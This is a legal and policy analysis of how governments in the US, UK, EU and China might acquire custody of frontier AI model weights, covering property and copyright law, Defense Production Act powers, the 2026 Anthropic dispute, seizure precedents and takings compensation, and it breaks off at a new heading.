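Courts have been reluctant to treat a file as a physical thing. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had uploaded Goldman Sachs's trading code to a server in Germany before leaving the bank. Prosecutors had charged him partly under a law against transporting stolen goods, and the court held that he had taken no goods because he had taken nothing physical. Congress amended the federal trade secrets law later that year to close another gap the case exposed.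 In England, the Court of Appeal decided in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a firm couldn't keep a customer's database until the customer paid its bill, because something intangible can't be possessed in law.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, which are rights that a person enforces by suing, such as a debt. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can attract personal property rights even if it belongs to neither category. The Act mentions things that are "digital or electronic in nature", which describes weights reasonably well, but it leaves the courts to decide which things qualify.

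Weights probably don't fit this third category anyway. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, thought that a thing in the category should be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with anyone else's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because the shared ledger stops its holder from spending it twice. A model file isn't, because any number of holders can each run a copy without impairing the others' use. The Commission thought that ordinary digital files fail the test for the same reason. The Act doesn't contain the test, so a court could take a broader view, but a public body that relied on this for its title would be taking a risk.

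### What a transfer has to assemble

No document can give a buyer of model weights a right that holds against everybody, including strangers who never dealt with the seller, as a buyer of land gets. The buyer has to assemble that kind of ownership from an assignment of the developer's rights, delivery of the file, deletion of the other copies, and a ban on the developer using what it still knows.

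Assigning a model to a public body is the easy part of the legal work. The developer signs over its trade secret rights in the weights, any copyright in the weights and code, and the relevant patents, or at least licences to them. It must also transfer its confidentiality agreements with staff and partners, because otherwise the public body may have no contract with the people best placed to leak the model. The assignment should cover the versions saved during training as well as the final one.

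Delivering the weights to the public body and deleting the company's copies give that body exclusive use of the model, as the land register does for the owner of a house. Deletion matters even where the law already forbids the company to use the model, because it would be difficult to prove that the company had secretly run it on its own servers.

The ban on reuse is harder to draft. If it covers only the weights, the developer can still train a replacement, perhaps by distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one's stored answers. A ban that covered the data, the methods and the engineers' knowledge would prevent this, but it could close the company, which would make the measure close to nationalisation. A compromise would be more a licensing rule than a property right. It might forbid the developer to use the old model's outputs or saved versions and require permission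 before it trained another model with similar dangerous abilities.

Even a complete set of these measures binds only some people. A foreign company that independently trained an equally capable model would owe the new owner nothing. Someone who innocently received stolen weights would generally become liable only once they knew, or had reason to know, where the weights came from. The public body would also have to keep taking reasonable steps to protect the secret. If it never sold access to the model and never meant to, a thief could claim that the weights no longer had the economic value that trade secret law requires. The American statute counts potential value, so this argument would probably fail in the United States, but a public body would be safer if criminal laws on classified information also protected the weights.

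### Other claims on the same weights

The developer can assign only the rights it has, and other companies may already have rights in the model. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end sooner, but the announcement excluded model weights from that category.

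Suppose the US government had then taken over one of those models through an agreement with OpenAI alone. OpenAI could assign its rights and delete its copies, but Microsoft would still have its licence and, if it was serving the model from its own data centres, a copy. OpenAI would have no obvious power to cancel the licence just because it had promised the model to the government. The American definition of an owner includes people with a licence in a trade secret, so Microsoft might even be able to sue as one. The government would have to bring Microsoft into the agreement or direct a separate order at it. It would have to do the same for any models Microsoft had built from OpenAI's, and there could be more of these the later it acted.

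Cloud hosts that own no shares in the developer pose a simpler problem. They own the hardware, but their contracts normally leave the rights in stored data with the customer. A host may be owed rent, but *Your Response* suggests that in England it would have no right to keep the weights as security for an unpaid bill unless its contract provided one. However, a host that sells access to the model may have promised its own customers continued service, and its backups need to be deleted like everyone else's.

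A lender may have a stronger claim. Under American commercial law, a company can pledge its intangible assets, including trade secrets, as security for a loan. The lender's claim usually survives a sale that it didn't approve, so a public body that bought a model could take it subject to a bank's rights. If the developer then defaulted, the bank could in principle try to sell the rights in a dangerous model to recover its money. Before buying, a public body would search the register of such claims and get the lenders to release their claims on the model.

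Customers who have adapted the model have a different kind of claim. Many leave the original weights unchanged and use their own data to train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. For example, a block of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. A common type of adapter represents changes to that block with two smaller blocks, one of 10,000 by 16 and the other of 16 by 10,000. Together these hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. The customer's contract may give it exclusive use of the adapter, but the adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so taking the model would disable every adapter built on it. If the public body also took the adapters, it would receive traces of confidential data that customers had agreed to share only with the developer.

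Authors whose work was used in training are the most numerous claimants. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books, according to Mills, but that finding concerned its library of files, not the weights. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on summaries of court opinions from its competitor Thomson Reuters. The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) describes it as apparently the first federal appellate ruling on training and fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A ruling that training broke the law doesn't settle whether the weights are themselves an illegal copy. This matters to any later owner because American courts can order the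 destruction of infringing copies, whoever holds them.

### Whether weights contain copies of other people's work

Two European courts considered this within a week of each other in November 2025. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability didn't deny copying Getty's pictures for training. But Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its training claim near the end of the trial, after Stability's witnesses testified that the training had taken place on servers outside the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

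Getty kept a narrower claim, that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing. The term includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. The judge rejected the claim on November 4 because an infringing copy must be a copy, and on the evidence the weights never contained or stored any of Getty's works, as Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She also found that downloading the weights in the UK amounted to importing them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Using a model that stays on a foreign server does not count as importing it.

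Rough arithmetic supports her view of the model. An early version of Stable Diffusion was a file of about 4 gigabytes, and its training set had around 2 billion images. That leaves about 2 bytes per image, which is too little to store them all. But a model could still memorise a few works that appear many times in its training data, and song lyrics appear all over the internet.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court compared the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts and concluded that the model had memorised them. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), this memorisation is a reproduction because the work has a physical form in the model and a user can make it perceptible again. This applies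 even though nobody could identify a separate block of data containing the song. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* compares this reasoning to older rulings on compression and thumbnails, which also store a work in a changed form.

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as a direct contradiction. They do use different ideas of what a copy is, but the evidence also differed. The model in the German case produced lyrics almost on request, whereas Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion contained its pictures, so both courts could be right about the model they considered. American law may not settle the matter soon. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the court in *Kadrey*, a case that authors brought against Meta, didn't analyse weights as copies and treated harm to the market for the originals as the most important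 factor.

Both losing sides have appealed. The judge in Getty's case gave it permission to appeal because its argument had a real prospect of success, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing in the Court of Appeal in November 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty still doesn't claim that the model is or includes a copy, but argues that the rule on imports doesn't require one. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI disputes the German court's account of how models work and maintains that they store no copies that users can simply call up.

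The High Court's ruling helps a British public owner. A national laboratory could download an American model without importing an infringing copy, as long as the model, like Stable Diffusion, stored no protected works. If Getty won its appeal, the laboratory would be worse off than an ordinary user, who could avoid the import rule by using the model on a foreign server. The laboratory would have to hold the weights, because that is the purpose of custody. It would also find it hard to plead ignorance, since developers are widely known to train on copyrighted data. Parliament could solve this with an exemption.

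The Munich ruling would cause problems sooner, because a public owner in Germany would make a new copy of every memorised work each time it loaded the weights onto another server. In 2026 the same chamber decided a second case mostly in GEMA's favour, against Suno, which runs a music generator, over six songs including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". The order, published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), forbids Suno to store the songs in Germany as parameters in its model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Blocking the songs in the model's answers wouldn't satisfy such an order, because they would still be in the weights. The holder would have to remove them from the model, buy a licence, or move the model abroad.

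In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, wrote that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining should in principle cover the training of language models, if the developer had lawful access and the authors hadn't reserved their rights. The Munich court had held that the exception covers compiling the training data but not training itself. Szpunar's opinion, which Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) summarises, doesn't bind the Court of Justice, and he thought the question hypothetical in the case before him. His reading would help a public owner less than a developer, since a body that takes over a finished model copies the weights to run them and may do no training. EU law lets member states make copyright exceptions for public security, and a German government that wanted to host a dangerous model would probably need to use that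 power.

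## Which legal powers could a government use to take a model?

A developer that agrees to a transfer can sign over whatever rights it has. If it refuses, the government needs a law that lets it act without the developer's consent, and most such laws don't let it take ownership of the model. A power to direct lets officials tell a company what to supply and to whom, while a power to block lets them stop a release, a sale or an export. Only a power to acquire would make the model public property. In 2026 the US government threatened to use a power to direct against Anthropic and later blocked two of the company's models. It didn't try to acquire either model, and probably no statute would have allowed it to.

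### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In September 2026, Trump said that this Act and existing national security laws already gave the government enough power over AI threats. However, experts warned that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

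According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Defense Production Act (DPA) now has three parts. Title I covers orders to companies, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including one to gather information. The original Title II let the president requisition equipment and materials that defence urgently needed, with compensation, if other ways of getting them had failed. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953, and the Act now mostly gives the government power to direct companies.

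The Pentagon came close to using Title I on an AI developer in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had originally accepted those terms. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company complied by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined the demands Hegseth might have made and found that some had a much stronger legal basis than others.

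The mildest demand a government could make is for priority. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of all its other work, and the government regularly uses this power, including for software. Applied to a model, it would put the government's requests ahead of those of other customers, who would still get the same product a little later.

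Title I also lets the president force a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling. He can allocate materials, services and facilities too, on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, the government has barely used that power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let it go.

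Under the Commerce Department's regulations for allocation under the DPA, an order called a directive can require a company to stop using its services or facilities for one purpose and use them for another. Officials could try to write a directive that told a developer to withdraw a model from the public and run it only for a national laboratory. This would be the closest thing to public custody that the DPA offers, but the developer would keep the weights. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its civilian distribution. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the government might have to argue that the computing power was scarce, rather than the model.

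### Products that a company doesn't make

The biggest legal dispute is over whether the government can order a company to supply something it doesn't already sell. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have assumed it can. Baker disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have stated so large a power clearly in the Act, and didn't. The regulations partly support him, since they normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

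The major questions doctrine also favours the narrower reading. Under this doctrine, courts doubt that Congress meant to give the executive a vast power through ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best answer is that the DPA is clearly a law for directing the economy, so Congress plainly did intend some compulsion. That answer gets weaker the further a demand goes beyond priority delivery of an existing product.

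Suppose the Pentagon had demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, under different terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here but doesn't settle the matter.

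An order to retrain Claude and remove its safety training would look much more like a demand for a new product. The government could cite the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. But in 2015 and 2016 the FBI made a similar demand, trying to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused on the ground that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The comparison is limited because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a much weaker law for this purpose than the DPA.

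A demand for the weights themselves falls between these two. The file already exists, so the developer doesn't have to build anything. But a developer of closed models sells answers rather than weights, so it could reject the order by arguing that it doesn't supply weights. OpenAI would find this argument harder to make than most developers would, because it has already taken a copy of o3 to Los Alamos.

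The First Amendment gives developers another defence against retraining. If a developer's choices in training are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's restrictions on surveillance forces the company to express values it rejects. The law on this is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The argument is weaker against a transfer, because a government that takes the weights and runs them itself doesn't make the developer say anything. A ban on publishing the weights might raise a separate problem, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear that this protection covers weights, because people can't read them as they can source code.

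Even if the government won on all these points, the DPA wouldn't clearly give it title to the model. A compelled contract might deliver a copy of the weights, and the government might own that copy. But the Act is meant for obtaining goods and services, and it has no provision that ends the supplier's own rights. The developer would still have its own copies, and ordering it to delete them would be an unusual use of a supply contract.

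Title VII lets the president require reports and inspect premises and property in order to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in an executive order, since rescinded, that made developers report on their training, their safety tests and their model weights. An official might be tempted to argue that weights are information and demand the file as well. This would stretch a reporting power a long way, and the developer would again keep its copy. Title VII would be more useful before a transfer, to find out which copies exist and where they are. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000. At Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, which was running at more than $47 billion a year, the company took in that much about every seven seconds. (The Act also allows a prison sentence of up to a year, which executives would probably take more seriously.)

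### Whether the Act has been renewed

Most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap law that funded the government until December 11 and extended other programmes, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). That summary doesn't mention the DPA, but an August text of the extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry to December 11. Phillips's report later in September that the Act would expire in December is consistent with that date.

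News searches in early December found no further renewal of the DPA. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate leaders were still negotiating a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill. The White House had suggested a stopgap that could run through March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Congress seems more likely to pass another short extension of the DPA than to let it end, since it has reauthorised the law at least 53 times since 1950. But Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, and a government that planned to rely on the DPA might be unable to use it if an AI emergency fell during such a lapse.

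A longer renewal of the DPA would probably come with new limits. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a rewrite of the DPA as a proposed amendment to the defence bill. Under the Financial Services bill, the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, so this limit would add a step but would not stop a determined president.

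### What the government did to Anthropic

Hegseth's deadline passed on February 27 without a DPA order. That day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any commercial business with the company. As Rozenshtein had pointed out two days earlier, this label is hard to reconcile with the DPA threat. A DPA order would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the designation implied that the military couldn't safely use it.

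Harris and Cho, two analysts at the Congressional Research Service, give the fullest neutral account of what followed. The Defense Department made designations under two statutes that both concern what the government buys. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order to the agencies. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, then put Anthropic back on its lists. On August 27, the same judge permanently blocked that designation and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies must make decisions.

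The appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on the other designation on September 25, so the Defense Department can keep Anthropic's products off its own systems. The two rulings concern different statutes and don't strictly contradict each other. Together they leave the government with considerable freedom to choose what it buys, but much less to punish a company by restricting what others buy from it. A developer whose model was taken soon after a public quarrel with the administration could also use the California ruling to argue that the real reason for the transfer was retaliation.

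The government's buying power gave it little leverage. Anthropic's defence contract was worth at most $200 million, or 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. By late May, that revenue figure had more than tripled. The day after the designation, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

Export controls restricted Anthropic's models far more. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 12, the Commerce Department reportedly required the company to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States much like a shipment abroad, so export controls can apply to domestic users. Anthropic then disabled both models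 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every customer's citizenship. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models.

The government completely blocked two frontier models for 18 days without owning anything. But an export control does not address the danger of a model that is dangerous even when only its developer has it, because the developer keeps the weights.

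### Ownership by agreement

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government buy a "critical technology item", and a frontier model could plausibly qualify. The government can buy only from a willing seller and with money that Congress has appropriated. Purchases to fix a single industrial shortfall require an act of Congress if they total more than $50 million. The president can waive that requirement in an emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and Trump did so several times in April 2026 for energy projects.

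The administration has used similar laws to acquire shares. The Cato Institute counted 34 federal stakes in private companies in September 2026, and its count has since reached 41. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* finds that almost no statute expressly lets the government take equity as part of a grant, contract or regulatory process. The administration has relied on broad wording that doesn't rule it out. For example, it acquired its 9.9% stake in Intel through the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Senators proposed an amendment to require the government to take shares or warrants from subsidised companies, but the Senate never adopted it.

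The Defense Department relied on Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the mining company MP Materials, in a deal that could bring its stake to 15%. Title III doesn't mention shares, but it lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law" in most respects. The bill to renew the DPA would ban new equity purchases under the Act that bring the government's holding to 15% or more. A 1945 law also requires an agency to get specific authority from Congress before it acquires a corporation to act as its agent, which might be an obstacle to a majority stake in an AI developer. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise industries they favour.

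These doubts have had little effect because the companies agreed to the deals. Intel is unlikely to sue over a bargain it has just signed, even if it signed under pressure. Similarly, a developer facing export controls and the loss of its federal contracts might feel forced to agree to hand over its model's weights, and few people outside the company would have standing to challenge the deal in court. Consent of this kind is probably the most realistic route to a transfer under current American law, but it wouldn't bind licensees such as Microsoft, and investors might sue the directors for giving the model away.

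### Seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. No statute authorised this, and he relied on his powers as president and commander-in-chief. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because the president's power to take property had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

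Truman had statutes available, including Title II of the Defense Production Act, which was still in force. His lawyers admitted he hadn't met the statutes' conditions and called one statute's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, which counted against him.

Courts usually analyse such cases using Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. It holds that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The power of a president who seized a model today would be uncertain at best. A court might well place the seizure in the weakest category, because Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and let it lapse. Introducing a weak bill is therefore risky for supporters of public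 custody, since a president could be in a worse legal position if Congress considered and rejected a custody law than if nobody had proposed one.

Presidents still have some power to seize property after *Youngstown*. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces and take possession of a plant that refuses to fill the order. Weights might conceivably count as articles, but the law is about running factories, and possession of a plant doesn't give the government title to what its owner knows. The president can also confiscate some foreign property during armed hostilities, but that wouldn't help against an American developer.

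The case is also a less reliable safeguard for a model than it was for a steel mill. The government held the mills for about eight weeks before the owners got them back. A government that took a model could copy it in minutes. A court could order it to return the weights and delete every copy, but the developer couldn't check whether it had complied.

### What a new statute would need

Congress could remove most of these difficulties by expressly authorising the government to acquire models, as it did for fissile material in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The statute would need to define the model broadly enough to include the code and any saved or compressed versions, but not so broadly that it covered thousands of customers' products. It would also need to transfer the developer's rights, override licences and lenders' claims, and require the developer to deliver the file and delete its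 own copies.

Congress would also have to choose which body receives the model, give that body the money and authority to run it, and forbid the developer from rebuilding it by distillation. The Constitution's Takings Clause would require the government to compensate the developer. The law should let a judge review the evidence soon after an emergency order, in closed session where necessary, and specify what happens if the order turns out to be wrong.

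A law aimed at one named company would also face the objection that it punishes the company by statute without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In 1974 Congress gave a federal agency "complete possession and control" of the White House tapes of Richard Nixon, who had just resigned as president, partly because an agreement would have let him destroy them. Nixon sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977, calling him "a legitimate class of one". So Congress can take custody of a particular person's recorded information when it has a good reason other than punishment. The tapes were easier to take than a model would be, since the government already had them. A general law covering any developer whose model met the trigger would still be legally safer than one written for Anthropic or OpenAI.

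It is unclear whether the next Congress will want to write a custody statute. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. A custody statute would involve defence, commerce, intelligence and the courts, so similar rivalry could slow it down even if most members liked the idea.

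### Powers in the EU, the UK and China

The EU has the clearest power to block a model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also evaluate a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, with access to its source code if necessary. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026.

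The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it. A recall doesn't give a government ownership of a dangerous model, and if it moves the model at all, it moves it back to the developer rather than into public custody. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little to limit how a security agency used a model it had acquired. The EU's treaties leave the choice between public and private ownership to the member states, so a French government would have to use French law to take over a model from Mistral, a developer based in Paris.

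The British government could get the power to acquire a model more easily than the American government could, because British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. Parliament can also act quickly. In February 2008, it took no more than three days to pass a bill for nationalising failing banks, and the government took over all the shares in the bank Northern Rock the day after it became law. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers direct how British Steel used its assets, including its blast furnaces, and enter the site by force if necessary. The company's Chinese parent remained the owner. A British law for AI could similarly transfer a model's weights to a public body, or leave them with the developer under ministers' orders.

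In an emergency, ministers might be able to take a model without a new act. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security in the UK, and these can allow the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Since it's uncertain whether weights count as property in English law, a developer could argue against confiscation. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind a purchase of sensitive assets, including software and valuable information. They could use it to stop a developer from selling its weights to a foreign buyer, but not to take weights from a developer that keeps them.

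Chinese law gives the state broad powers on paper, but there is much less reliable evidence about how officials would use them against an AI developer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data for an investigation or for national security. Both laws appear to let the state direct organisations, and an agency could plausibly use either to obtain a copy of a model. China can also block technology exports. In 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence.

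China's Civil Code allows the state to expropriate movable property in the public interest, with compensation, and to requisition it temporarily in an emergency. The Code leaves data to other laws, so whether these powers cover model weights is as uncertain as it is in England. In practice, the authorities may rarely need them. A state-backed fund took a 1% stake and a board seat in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, and a developer that depends on official goodwill would be unlikely to contest a taking in court. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their weights, and taking custody of those models would be pointless because others can already copy them.

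### Copies held abroad

All these powers are weaker abroad. A government can send inspectors into a data centre on its own territory, but it needs the host government's permission to do so in another country. It can, however, give orders to people and companies under its jurisdiction. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires American service providers served with a warrant to hand over data they control, even if the data is on a server in Ireland. The Act is for obtaining evidence and does not transfer ownership, but a custody statute could use the same approach. A court in San Francisco can order a developer there to delete a copy of a model in Dublin if the developer can do so remotely.

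This doesn't work when somebody else controls the foreign copy, such as a cloud company or a licensee with no American business to lose. The government could then try to persuade a foreign court that it now owns the model, but courts have been unreceptive to such claims. After the Iraqi revolution of 1958, the new government confiscated the property of the dead king, Faisal II, including his money and shares in New York. An American appeals court refused in 1965 to give the decree effect there. In 2003, the English Court of Appeal took the same view of intellectual property, holding that a Cuban law couldn't transfer British copyrights in Cuban songs. A statute that declared a model to be the property of the United States might therefore transfer the American rights in it but leave the developer as the lawful holder in London or Frankfurt. It would be safer to make the developer sign over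 the foreign rights, although a foreign court might disregard the transfer if it thought the government had forced the developer to sign.

The problem is worse for countries where developers have offices but keep their weights elsewhere. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could nationalise the British company. If the weights belonged to DeepMind's American parent and were on Google's servers in the United States, Britain would get the offices, the employment contracts and perhaps some of the code, but not the weights. Many of the researchers might resign. The American government could also forbid Google to export the weights, and Google would almost certainly obey, because the United States has more power over its business than Britain does.

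A Dutch case shows how a foreign state can retaliate. In September 2025, the Netherlands used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packages a large share of the company's chips, and the Chinese unit told its staff they could ignore instructions from the Dutch head office. European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's Chinese unit still depended on silicon wafers from Europe, which gave the Dutch side bargaining power. By contrast, a foreign subsidiary that already had a copy of a model's weights would need only chips and electricity to keep running the model.

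## What would the developer be paid, and who would be liable afterwards?

The US government would probably have to pay for a closed model's weights even if a statute authorized it to take them, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property, including trade secrets, for public use "without just compensation". The amount would depend on what kind of taking the transfer was and, even more, on what the government had done to the model beforehand.

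### Whether a transfer is a taking

American courts distinguish between acquiring property and regulating it. If the government acquires property for its own use, it owes compensation however good its reasons are. If it only restricts what the owner may do, courts usually decide whether the restriction is a taking, which requires compensation, by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978). These are how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser writes that the meaning of the last factor is often mysterious. Under the total-wipeout rule, a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of a property is a taking regardless of these factors. That rule comes from a 1992 case about land, and courts disagree about whether it applies to other kinds of property.

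The main case on acquiring movable property is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal price-support programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, just as seizing land would be, and that permission to sell the remaining raisins didn't count as a fair exchange.

The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the taking of trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and it applied the *Penn Central* factors. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential data to register their products. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 it explicitly allowed disclosure of health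 and safety data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for what it submitted in those periods.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, followed *Monsanto* in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain price increases and lets officials publish the companies' trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court refused to apply the total-wipeout rule, partly because a disclosure might reveal only part of a secret and leave much of its value. It also thought companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect such rules.

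These disclosure cases are an imperfect guide to a transfer. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that publishing a secret extinguishes it rather than moving it to a new owner, so the usual test for an acquisition is awkward to apply. When weights are transferred, the secret survives, the government uses it, and the developer has to delete its copies, which is much closer to what happened to the raisins. A court would probably treat this as an acquisition and require payment, although Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for a trade secret.

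The developer would have a good case under *Penn Central* too. If the government took the model, the developer would lose the model's entire value. It might have expected some regulation, but hardly the loss of the model itself. The answer could differ if the government took a copy and let the developer keep using its own, because the developer would then lose only its exclusive control.

### What the xAI lawsuit can settle

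xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is making a version of the takings claim against California. The state's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague.

A federal judge refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The judge accepted that dataset details could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). At the appeal hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding other disclosure laws (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*,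 2026).

If xAI lost, developers would learn little about their rights in model weights, because the law doesn't require them to disclose weights, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a group that supports the law, emphasises. A more important decision may come from the Supreme Court. The drug companies that lost in *Stolfi* have asked it to decide whether businesses in highly regulated industries can ever have protected expectations in their trade secrets, and xAI has filed a brief supporting them (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). In June, the justices asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court rules that such businesses can't have protected expectations, each new AI law would weaken developers' later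 claims for compensation.

### Arguments for paying nothing

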